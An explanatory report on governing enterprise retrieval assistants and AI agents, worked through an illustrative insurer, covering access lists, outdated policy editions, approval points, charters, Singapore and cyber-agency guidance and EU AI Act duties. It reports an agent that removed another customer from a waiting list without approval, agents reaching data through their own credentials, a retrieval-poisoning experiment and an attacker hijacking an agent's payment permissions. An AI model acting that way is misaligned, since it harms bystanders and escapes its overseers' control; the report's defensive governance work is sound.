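# Governing custom AI agents and retrieval systems in organisations: data access, sources, errors and human intervention

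## How retrieval systems and custom agents work in an organisation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) coined the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* for a language model they had joined to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, such as a search, a database or a payment system. Organisations use RAG to answer staff questions from their own documents, and agents to do work in their business systems. The two often overlap, since a document search can be one of an agent's tools.

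The example throughout this report is an invented insurer with 3,000 staff and 200,000 documents: policy wordings, claims manuals, personnel rules and fraud investigation files. Each week, its assistant answers 10,000 staff questions and its agent proposes 1,000 claim payments. All figures for the insurer are illustrative.

### One question, from documents to answer

A claims handler types, "Does the home policy cover a leak if the house stood empty for five weeks?" The customer renewed in March 2026 under the 2026 edition of the policy, which stops cover for leaks once a home has been empty for 30 days, so the right answer is no. The answer would have been yes under the 2024 edition, which allowed 60 days.

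Most of the work behind the assistant's reply happened before the handler typed anything. Software extracted the text of each document and cut it into passages, which the system stores and retrieves as units (engineers often call them "chunks"). Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends passages of 128 to 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) where users want precise facts, and whole paragraphs for legal documents. Neighbouring passages usually overlap a little, so that a sentence on the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. If the insurer uses 512-token passages that overlap by 64 tokens, a 10,000-token policy wording becomes 23 passages.

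Where a document is split can determine whether the system finds an answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline like those used in industry and traced its mistakes. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the pipeline missed the passage with the answer, because that passage referred only to "the country" and the name was in the previous passage. Insurance policies contain many such dependencies. A clause reading "this cover ends after 30 days" is of little use if splitting separates it from the heading that names the cover.

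Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, called an embedding. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a question about an "empty house" can lead to a clause about an "unoccupied home" even though they share no words. The index, the searchable store of passages, holds the embeddings alongside the text.

When the handler's question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too, and measures how closely it points in the same direction as each passage's embedding. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

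$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

In a simplified example where each embedding has two numbers, the question might be (0.8, 0.6), the clause on unoccupied homes (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about hire cars (0.96, −0.28). All three have length 1, so multiplying the question's numbers by the matching numbers in each text and adding the results gives the similarity. The clause ranks higher, with 0.96 against 0.60 for the passage about hire cars.

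The system then returns the *k* best matches, which is called "top-*k* search". The insurer sets *k* at 5, so a passage ranked sixth is left out even if it is relevant. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) lists this fault among those found in its case studies. Raising *k* helps only up to a point. Roitman warns that too many passages dilute the relevant one, and that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. Embeddings also do badly with product codes and rare names, so many systems run a keyword search alongside the similarity search and merge the two rankings.

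*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) points out that search methods rank by relevance and not by authorisation. The 200,000 documents include a fraud investigator's memo about a named customer, a leaking pipe and a house that may not have been empty. It closely matches the handler's question. The memo's access list, which records the people or groups who may read it, names only the investigation team. But that list belongs to the system where the memo was first filed, and the index holds a copy of the text. Unless the insurer attaches the access list to every passage and checks it at every search, the handler may get an answer based on a file they have no right to open.

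A passage that the handler is allowed to read can still be the wrong one. The 2024 and 2026 clauses differ by a single number, so their embeddings are almost identical and either may come first in the search results. With RAG, an organisation can change what the system draws on without retraining the model, as Lewis and colleagues showed by replacing the index, but somebody has to make the change. Roitman's procedure for a revised document is to delete every passage of the old version before inserting the new ones, so that no fragment remains. The insurer can't delete the 2024 edition because claims under it are still open, so it needs a date on each passage and a rule for using those dates.

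Finally, the system pastes the five passages, the question and some standing instructions into a prompt. Roitman's template tells the model to answer only from the passages, indicate when they are insufficient, and cite them by number. The model writes two or three sentences, each with a citation, and the handler reads them.

This arrangement does not force the model to follow those instructions. Leung and colleagues document a failure in which a model was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing. Even correct answers can come from the model's training rather than the passages. On one standard set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. This ability is useful for answering questions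 but a problem for readers who rely on citations, because a citation may not support the sentence it is attached to, or may support it only by chance when the model took the claim from its training.

### One payment, from claim to approval

Unlike the assistant described so far, which searches once and then answers, an agent can use the results to decide what to do next. Arceo and Narsing describe an agent's run as a cycle with three parts. The model produces text, the text contains a tool call, and the tool's response goes back to the model to start the next round. The run ends when the model calls no further tool and gives its final response.

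In a tool call, the model writes a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, for example "propose payment, claim 7731, £4,200". Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool if the rules allow it, and adds the result to the text that the model receives for its next step. The model has no direct connection to the payment system, so whoever writes that software can program it to refuse a request, cap the amount or hold the request until a person agrees.

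Suppose the handler's customer files a claim for the leak. The agent's run might go like this:

| Step | The model's request | The result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims database: open claim 7731 | Leak in a house empty for 35 days; repair invoice for £4,200; policy renewed in March 2026 |
| 2 | Policy search: leak, unoccupied home | A clause with a 60-day limit, from the 2024 edition |
| 3 | Payment history: claim 7731 | No earlier payment |
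| 4 | Payment tool: propose £4,200 | A reviewer approves, and the money goes out |
| 5 | No tool call | The model writes a closing note for the file |

The insurer owed nothing, because 35 days is past the 30-day limit in the customer's policy. Every tool worked, the amount matches the invoice and the log looks normal, but an outdated passage that would only have given the handler a wrong answer has now cost £4,200. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes how a mistake in one step can spread and grow in later ones. In its example, an invented stock figure leads a supply-chain agent to reorder the wrong quantity. The framework also lists errors in tool calls. A model may call a tool that does not exist, choose the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input, such as £42,000 instead of £4,200.

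Letting the agent search again would not necessarily have helped. In Roitman's sample program for repeated searching, the system checks after each round whether it has enough material and searches again if it doesn't. If it reaches the maximum number of rounds, it answers with whatever it has. In the leak claim, the material looked sufficient after the first search because the clause was on the right subject, came from a genuine policy and gave a definite answer.

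Step 4 contains an approval point, where the agent cannot continue until a person agrees. The reviewer sees an amount, a payee and a one-line explanation, "within the 60-day limit for unoccupied homes". If the reviewer opened the clause, they would see "2024 edition" at the top of the page. But they have approved ninety sound proposals since the morning, and they approve this one without opening the clause. IMDA notes that automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, gets worse when the machine has a good record. An approval point therefore does not guarantee that the reviewer checks the proposal.

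### What "custom" means

The insurer rents a language model rather than training its own, as most organisations do, and its competitors may rent the same one. The custom parts of the system are the documents in the index, the size of the passages, the value of *k*, the standing instructions, the tools, the permissions on those tools and the points at which a person must agree.

IMDA sorts these choices into action-space and autonomy. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Its autonomy is how much it can decide for itself about how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The insurer can adjust either without changing the model. It could remove the payment tool so that the agent only drafts recommendations, or keep the tool and have the agent follow a fixed procedure that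 begins by looking up the edition of the customer's policy. The fixed procedure would probably have prevented the bad payment.

*AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Weeger, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) divides its design into a basic stage, which retrieves passages and generates answers, and an enterprise stage with access control, monitoring and guardrails (filters on inputs and outputs). The paper found that existing open-source RAG systems often work well enough as applications but lack the enterprise features, so somebody has to add some of the most important parts. A team at the insurer could have a convincing demonstration running within days that still has no access lists.

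The model therefore does not cause every error. Of the sixteen types of error that Leung and colleagues distinguish, eight arise while the system is splitting, retrieving or ranking passages, before the model starts writing the answer. They leave out faults in the documents. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) includes those faults and places 40.9% of failures at the retrieval stage, including 7.4% from outdated documents, and 30.9% at the stage where the model writes. The insurer's proportions will differ, and the categories are less distinct than the decimals suggest, since a poor passage early on often causes a poor sentence later. A better model would also prevent some failures, for instance by detecting that a clause carries the wrong year. But it could not use a clause that nobody had put in the index, or determine that the fraud memo was off limits to the handler.

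Under IMDA's framework, organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee those agents remain accountable for what the agents do, even when other companies supplied the parts.

### Four questions for whoever is in charge

Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the others. Even if the insurer enforces every access list and every citation leads to a clause that supports the sentence, the handler still gets a wrong answer if the clause comes from the outdated 2024 edition. An organisation therefore has to ask four questions and answer each one separately.

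The first concerns data limits, which determine what the system may read, on whose behalf, and which tools it may use. The fraud memo is one example. Arceo and Narsing describe a less visible one, in which an agent calls tools with its own credentials instead of those of the person it is working for, and so reaches data that the person could not.

The handler needs to see which passage is cited for each sentence and which edition it came from, and needs some reason to believe that the passage supports the sentence. Weeger and colleagues include an interface that displays the passages behind an answer, which makes checking possible, but somebody still has to compare them with the answer.

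Organisations need to monitor errors because individual users see too few of them to judge how common they are. The insurer's 3,000 staff ask 10,000 questions a week, or about three each. If 2% of the answers are wrong, staff receive 200 wrong answers a week, but the average employee receives only one every fifteen weeks and may well not recognise it. Complaints will therefore badly undercount the errors, and the insurer can only find out whether the rate is 2% or 6% by measuring it.

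Human intervention covers which actions need a person's agreement, what that person has to look at, and who can switch the agent off. If an insurer's agent proposes 1,000 payments a week and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, the reviewing takes 50 hours a week. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, there are ten bad payments to catch, and a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time.

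## Setting the purpose, the owner and the legal duties

Several faults in the insurer's systems arose because nobody had decided, before the systems were built, whether the assistant should search fraud files, who would mark the 2024 policy edition as out of date, or whether an agent should propose a payment based on a single search. An organisation can settle such matters in a charter of one or two pages for each system. The charter sets out the permitted and excluded uses, the harm that a wrong answer or action could do, and the name of a person with the power to stop the system. The organisation then lists the system in a central inventory.

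### Writing the charter

A charter needs to list excluded uses because a language model will attempt almost any request. A manager at the insurer could ask the assistant which of six claims handlers deserves promotion. The assistant can search the personnel rules and would probably produce a ranking, although nobody designed or tested it for that.

To estimate harm, IMDA multiplies out the usual two parts of risk, how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Access to sensitive data, the power to change records and actions that are hard to undo all make a failure worse. Complex tasks, greater autonomy and contact with outside systems make one more likely. At the illustrative error rates used earlier, the insurer gets 200 wrong answers and ten bad payment proposals a week. If one in twenty of the wrong answers reaches a customer and costs £100 to put right, the assistant's errors cost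 £1,000. If the average bad payment is £2,000 and the reviewers miss them all, the agent's errors cost £20,000. The agent makes one-twentieth as many errors as the assistant, and they cost twenty times as much. (These averages leave out rare and severe harms, such as an answer that reveals the fraud memo and ruins an investigation.)

Sometimes the estimate shows that the organisation doesn't need an agent. IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better. One such task is comparing the number of days a house stood empty with the limit in the customer's policy, once somebody has recorded both numbers.

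The owner should be one person with authority over the work the system does. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the consultancy PwC Singapore gives a report-drafting system a "use case owner", who is accountable for whether the system suits its purpose and has proper human oversight. Other teams advise on risk, maintain the software and check the drafts. Without an owner, everyone involved in the £4,200 payment could hold someone else responsible, since IT kept the system running, the claims team supplied the documents and the reviewer approved what was on the screen. The owner must also be able to switch the system off without asking permission, which rules out a junior project manager or the supplier.

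The inventory lists each system's owner, purpose, model, data, tools and next review date. It works best when it also controls access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber agencies, recommends regularly comparing the inventory with the agents that are running and denying access to any that are not listed. Under that rule, an unlisted agent at the insurer couldn't open the claims database. The inventory should also cover agents inside purchased software, since a routine update can add them. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, limits such agents by default to the supplier's own product.

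Short charters for the insurer's two systems might look like this (all details are illustrative):

| | Staff assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer staff questions about policies, claims procedure and personnel rules, with citations | Propose payments of up to £5,000 on home insurance claims |
| Excluded uses | Deciding claims; answering customers directly; assessing employees or job applicants; pricing life or health cover | Releasing money; refusing or reducing a claim; changing bank details; handling injury claims or claims under fraud investigation |
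| Data and tools | Documents that the person asking may already open; no tool that changes anything | One claim at a time, with that customer's policy and payment history; one tool for filing proposals |
| Main harms | A customer hears the wrong terms; a confidential file reaches the wrong employee | Money goes to someone who is not owed it; one fault repeats across hundreds of claims |
| Owner | Head of claims support | Claims director |
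| Who can stop it | The owner, a named deputy or the IT duty manager | The same roles, and any payment reviewer |
| Work during a stoppage | Staff search the manuals themselves | Handlers assess the claims |
| First stage | One team of 50 staff | 50 claims a week, which a handler also assesses separately |
| Next review | Every six months, or when someone adds a document collection | Every month, and before any change of model, tool or limit |

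The payment agent has tighter limits because its mistakes are harder to catch and reverse. A handler who reads a wrong answer can still check the policy before speaking to the customer, whereas the insurer may never recover money it has paid out. The cap of £5,000 a claim also limits the damage, since at 1,000 claims a week the agent can propose at most £5 million a week. Without it, a single misplaced digit could produce a payment larger than the claims director ever intended. The payment software, rather than the model's instructions, has to enforce the cap.

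Even so, the £4,200 payment on claim 7731 would have passed every limit in the agent's charter, because it was a home claim for less than £5,000 and nobody suspected fraud. Only the first stage might have exposed the error, because a handler assessing the same claim separately could have noticed that the agent had relied on the 2024 edition.

### Official guidance from Singapore and six cyber agencies

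*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) announced IMDA's framework on 22 January. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary guidance, grouped under four headings that IMDA calls dimensions.

*Assess and bound the risks upfront* covers the choice of tasks and the limits on an agent's tools, data and autonomy. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

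*Make humans meaningfully accountable* means dividing responsibilities among senior managers, product teams, security staff and users, and setting out suppliers' duties in contracts. It also includes approval points before high-stakes or irreversible actions. At the insurer, senior managers would decide whether an agent may propose payments, and the product team would build and test it within the limits of that decision.

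Under *Implement technical controls and processes*, IMDA recommends building limits into software, testing agents before release, introducing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards. It also asks organisations to decide in advance which changes will require a new review. For example, rewording a prompt might need only a light check, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full review.

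*Enable end-user responsibility* concerns the people who work with agents, who need to know what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and whom to contact when it does. IMDA also warns about lost skills. The insurer plans for handlers to assess claims during a stoppage, but handlers who have spent two years only approving proposals may no longer know how.

The framework's case studies are the companies' own accounts of what they did. They are useful patterns to copy, but they give little evidence about whether organisations that follow the framework have fewer failures.

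The six cyber agencies take a stricter position. They are the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They published their guidance on 1 May, according to CISA (2026). It is not binding either, and a disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice.

The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend starting small and expanding an agent's access and autonomy in steps, with a way to withdraw both after failures. Until security practices and testing methods mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

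In one of their invented scenarios, which could happen at the insurer, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts to save time, and checks its permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's permissions to approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real incident in August that shows why reversibility matters. To complete a user's request, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it.

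Singapore's framework and the agencies' guidance mostly agree, but they differ on payments. IMDA includes a case study of an agent that runs a company's monthly payroll under strict controls. On a plain reading of the agencies' advice, neither payroll nor claims payment is a low-risk, non-sensitive task. The insurer's charter lets the agent propose payments but not release them. This reduces the conflict with the agencies' advice but doesn't remove it, because the agent still reads customers' personal data and a tired reviewer may approve whatever it proposes. If the insurer goes ahead, it departs from that advice, and the charter should record who accepted the risk and why.

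### When the EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk

Suppose the insurer is based in the UK and also insures homes in Ireland. The EU's AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

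The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) set out two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product, or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. For an insurer, the important entries in Annex III are recruitment, decisions about employees such as promotion and dismissal, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Home insurance claims are not listed, so neither of the insurer's systems appears to be high-risk under its charter. The promotion ranking could be high-risk, which is a good reason for the charter to exclude it.

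Some systems with a listed use are not classed as high-risk because they do only a narrow or preparatory task. Software that puts job applications into a common format might qualify for this exception. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's reading of the draft guidelines, a system that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory. The exception also doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or health.

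The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026), Jones Day nevertheless expects regulators to use them as a benchmark. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

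### Provider or deployer

Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the company that uses it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". An insurer that builds an assistant around a rented model and runs it under its own name is therefore probably the assistant's provider as well as its deployer, although many companies assume that renting a model makes them deployers only. The company that trained the model remains the provider of the model.

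If the insurer had bought a finished assistant, it would begin as a deployer only. Under Article 25, it would become the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

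Turning the assistant into a tool for pricing life insurance would do this, even if nobody changed the model, but adding claims manuals to the index would not.

The charter matters legally because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. When the insurer is the provider, its own documents help determine whether the system is high-risk. But a written exclusion offers little protection if managers openly use the assistant to rank staff and the owner does nothing.

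Providers of high-risk systems have the longer list of duties. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists risk management, quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a formal assessment of conformity. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions. Under Article 26, they must also do the following:

- **Oversight:** assign it to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
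- **Logs:** keep those under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- **Monitoring:** watch how the system performs, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.
- **Notice:** tell employees before using such a system at work, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them.

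Financial firms can meet some of the monitoring and logging duties through the governance rules they already follow. An insurer that uses AI to price life or health cover has to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it first uses the system.

### Which duties apply when

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems for both providers and deployers. It did not postpone every duty, and the National Law Review warns companies against treating it as a general pause.

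| Applies from | Systems and duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | All AI systems: measures to support staff's understanding of AI (the Omnibus softened this duty) |
| 2 August 2026 | Systems that deal directly with people: telling them that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, and life and health insurance pricing |
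| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys |

The high-risk rules will apply to a system that entered service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private insurer that launched a life insurance pricing tool in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design would therefore be exempt. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave a system alone, which is a poor incentive for software that needs regular correction.

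### Data protection duties that already apply

The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place, and the GDPR has applied since 2018. It covers the insurer's Irish customers whether or not a system is high-risk. The insurer needs a lawful basis for using their personal data, must use no more of it than the purpose requires, and needs a contract governing what the model's supplier may do with it. Health data, which appear in injury claims, need a further justification. If the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the insurer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts. (British customers fall under the UK's own version of the law, whose rules on automated decisions are somewhat looser.)

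Article 22 of the GDPR is most directly relevant to the payment agent. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

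Paying a valid claim in full is unlikely to prompt a complaint. Refusing a claim or reducing the payment affects what the customer is owed under a contract, so the agent's charter leaves both decisions to a handler.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person reviews it at the end of the process. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to consider the relevant data. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. If the insurer let the agent recommend refusals and the reviewer approved ninety in a row without opening a policy, a customer could argue that the software had made the decision.

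### How common such governance is

Deloitte's 2026 survey of more than 3,000 business and technology leaders found that only about one in five companies had a mature model for governing AI agents. The finding is usually quoted as 80% lacking mature governance. Deloitte sells advice on governance, so it benefits if the gap looks large. The respondents also rated their own companies, and "mature" sets a high standard. A company with a charter, an owner and an inventory for its two agents might well have rated its governance as less than mature. The survey supports the conclusion that many companies have adopted agents faster than they have written rules for them, but it does not show that 80% have no rules.

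### Light rules or strict ones

The case for starting with light rules is that heavy rules cost more and can lead people to work around them. Parliament and the Council gave late technical standards and a compliance burden "heavier than expected" as reasons for the Omnibus. Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences, which would have been hard if every password reset had needed an engineer's approval. Slow approval can also create risks. If the insurer takes four months to approve a document assistant, some handlers will paste customers' claims into a public chatbot, where the insurer has no access lists or logs.

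Those who favour strict rules reply that permissions are harder to withdraw than to grant. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents came to rely on the over-privileged one, so restricting it later would have disrupted their work too. Early success is also weak evidence of safety. At the illustrative error rate of 1%, an agent has about a 60% chance of making no errors in its first 50 proposals, so a manager may see a clean record and raise the cap just before the first bad payment.

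MSD has a light approval route for agents with little autonomy, an impact assessment for those with moderate autonomy, and technical review and testing for the most autonomous. A charter and an inventory entry would take the insurer an afternoon and are worth requiring for every system. The stricter steps should apply to any system that can move money, change a record or affect what a customer is owed. The staff assistant can take the light route under its present charter. If someone proposes giving it a tool that emails customers, the owner should write a new charter and put it through the stricter review before anyone switches the tool on.

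## Choosing and preparing the documents

The charter lets the staff assistant search only documents that the person asking is already allowed to open. The protection this gives depends on the permissions the insurer has set over the years, and in many organisations staff can open far more than anyone intended. Before the software indexes any files, somebody has to check who can open them and decide which ones the assistant needs.

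### Files that were open all along

Security staff call it oversharing when more people can open a file than need to. It often starts with a folder's permissions. A personnel manager at the insurer creates a folder and gives access to "everyone" because adding forty names is tedious. Three years later a colleague saves a salary review there, and it inherits the folder's permissions. Hardly anyone knows the folder exists, so this causes no trouble until the insurer launches its assistant. A claims handler, breaking no rule, asks it how pay rises work. The software checks the access list correctly and returns five passages, including part of the salary review.

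Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's own emails and files, ran into this problem in 2024. Many of those files sit in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage and sharing system. In August, Willison (2024), in *Top companies ground Microsoft Copilot over data governance concerns*, called the trouble "banal", since many companies lacked the privacy controls to switch such a tool on safely. In November, Business Insider reported that some customers' employees could read an executive's inbox or sensitive personnel documents. The report, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024), attributed this to IT departments that had chosen "allow all" instead of selecting individual users. Delve, an older Microsoft search tool, had drawn similar complaints, which Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online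 Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) also attributes to careless permissions, usually set for a whole site (a team's shared library) at once.

Tools for finding overshared or outdated files have improved a good deal since Microsoft Copilot launched. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that security at the launch came "through obscurity" and considers the technical landscape very different now. In November 2026, Microsoft made generally available an agent that lists overshared, outdated and ownerless sites at an administrator's request.

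Permissions seem to have improved less. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 327 IT and security managers in the UK and US. Only 43% had fully reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools, and 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff. While 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour. Syskit, which ran the survey, sells software for managing permissions, so it benefits from alarming figures. But Microsoft, which has the opposite interest, also calls oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot.

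### Auditing 400 files

The insurer can check its own files instead of relying on surveys. Suppose it draws 400 of its 200,000 documents at random, and someone who knows the business compares each access list with the people who need the document. If the reviewer finds four documents open to too many people, that is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 2,000 wrongly open files in the whole collection.

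Four is a small number to build an estimate on. The usual 95% range runs from the rate *p*<sub>L</sub>, at which finding four or more would have been a 2.5% chance, to the rate *p*<sub>U</sub>, at which finding four or fewer would have been:

$$P(X \ge 4 \mid 400,\, p_L) = 0.025 \qquad P(X \le 4 \mid 400,\, p_U) = 0.025$$

The solutions are about 0.27% and 2.5%, or roughly 550 to 5,100 files. If each check takes three minutes, the audit takes 20 hours, while checking every file would take 10,000. A sample of 1,600 with the same error rate would narrow the range to about 1,150 to 3,200 files but take 80 hours. The insurer would probably do better to use the extra 60 hours to start fixing the wrongly open files, since even 550 are too many.

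The auditor should look at the folder around each of the four files, because one wrong setting there may have exposed hundreds of others. Random sampling is bad at finding rare but very damaging files. A single list of planned redundancies, for example, would have a 0.2% chance of being in the sample. So the auditor should also sign in as an ordinary claims handler and search for words such as "redundancy", "salary" and "investigation". Even a sample of 400 with no wrongly open files would be consistent with up to about 1,500 of them in the whole collection.

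### Everything, or only approved collections

An organisation can index all its documents and hide those that look risky, or index only documents that someone has approved. Microsoft offers Copilot customers a version of each approach.

With Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, administrators approve up to 100 sites after checking their permissions. Copilot then searches only those sites and the files that users own, have recently used or have had shared with them. In Microsoft's example, a marketing specialist asks Copilot about budgets and gets material from a budgeting site whose owner never secured it because few people knew about it. Copilot stops using that site once the administrator leaves it off the list.

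Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes how administrators can hide chosen sites from Copilot and company-wide search. A hidden site's content stays in the index, and anyone with permission can still open the files. The change can take over a week to take effect on a site with more than 500,000 items. Users could also still find files they had recently opened on a hidden site, until Microsoft (2026) announced the end of that exception in July.

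Both settings reduce coverage, and Microsoft warns that they may make Copilot's answers less accurate and complete. The insurer can estimate the loss. Suppose it reads 500 questions from the pilot and finds that 40,000 documents, mostly policy wordings, claims manuals and personnel rules, are enough to answer 90% of them. Indexing only those documents would leave about 1,000 of the 10,000 weekly questions unanswered. If staff spent six minutes searching manually for each answer, that would take 100 hours a week (all figures are illustrative). Indexing all 200,000 documents would save some of those hours, but it would also make about 2,000 files with overly broad permissions available for answering questions.

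For the insurer, the stronger argument is for indexing only selected documents, because an error in another safeguard can't expose a document that was never in the index. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes how a coding error in early 2026 let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent and Drafts folders, despite a policy meant to prevent this. Microsoft told ITPro that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see, but the label still failed to keep the emails out of Copilot's summaries. The argument for indexing everything is that nobody can predict what staff will ask, and the answer may be in a project file that no one would think to nominate. A small firm with tidy permissions might reasonably choose that approach.

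Leaving documents out also matters when one system serves many people without checking each person's permissions. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that a model trained on company documents can serve the whole company only if everyone may read all of those documents, and that adding restricted material reduces the number of people who may use the model. A shared index can avoid this trade-off, but only if the software checks the access list at every search.

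The insurer therefore indexes only approved collections. Each needs a named owner and an audit of who can open it. The insurer excludes drafts, personal folders, email and the fraud investigation files. If the fraud investigators want an assistant, they can have a separate index. The insurer then uses the log of unanswered questions to decide which collection to consider next.

### The facts each document should carry

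Most of the controls in the rest of the system depend on information that somebody has to attach to the document before indexing. For the 2026 edition of the home policy, it might look like this:

| Fact | Example | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of home products | Approves changes, settles conflicts and receives reports of wrong answers |
| Date | Covers policies starting or renewing from 1 January 2026 | Selects the right edition for a customer |
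| Version | 2026 edition; follows the 2024 edition | Appears beside the citation, and tells the software which passages to replace after a correction |
| Sensitivity | Internal | Decides which index may hold it and whether its text may go to an outside supplier |
| Access list | All staff | The software checks it at every search |
| Expiry | Review by 1 January 2027 | Prompts the owner, and removes the document from search if nobody responds |

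The software must copy these facts to every passage, along with an identifier for the document. Of the six, the owner seems to be the one organisations most often lack. In the survey Poireault reports, 47% of respondents named teams, groups and sites without an owner as a key concern. If a document has no owner, nobody is prompted to review it when it reaches its expiry date.

Filling in the table for 200,000 documents would take years, which is another reason to start with 40,000. Most of the work can also be done once for each collection. All the claims manuals can share an owner, a sensitivity level and an access list, so only the dates and versions need to be filled in document by document.

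### Outdated and conflicting versions

The 2024 edition has to stay in the index for open claims, so ranking the newest document first would give some handlers the wrong terms. The search should use the date the customer's policy started or last renewed. For claim 7731, filtering on that date removes the 2024 edition before the software ranks any documents. If a handler asks a general question without a date, the assistant should ask for one or give both limits with their editions.

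The date a file was last modified is a poor way to tell which edition of a policy is current. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in the 2024 edition this May, that file will have the latest date in the folder, even if a newer edition has replaced it.

The share of failures that *The Deterministic Horizon* traced to outdated documents doesn't measure how strongly a bad passage influences an answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of this. Researchers added five false passages for each question and got the false answer they wanted 97% of the time on a standard question set. They designed those passages to rank highly and to mislead, so an old policy edition should do less damage. But an old clause that reaches the model reads exactly like a current one. The insurer can measure the effect by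 running 50 questions whose answers differ between editions, with and without the date filter.

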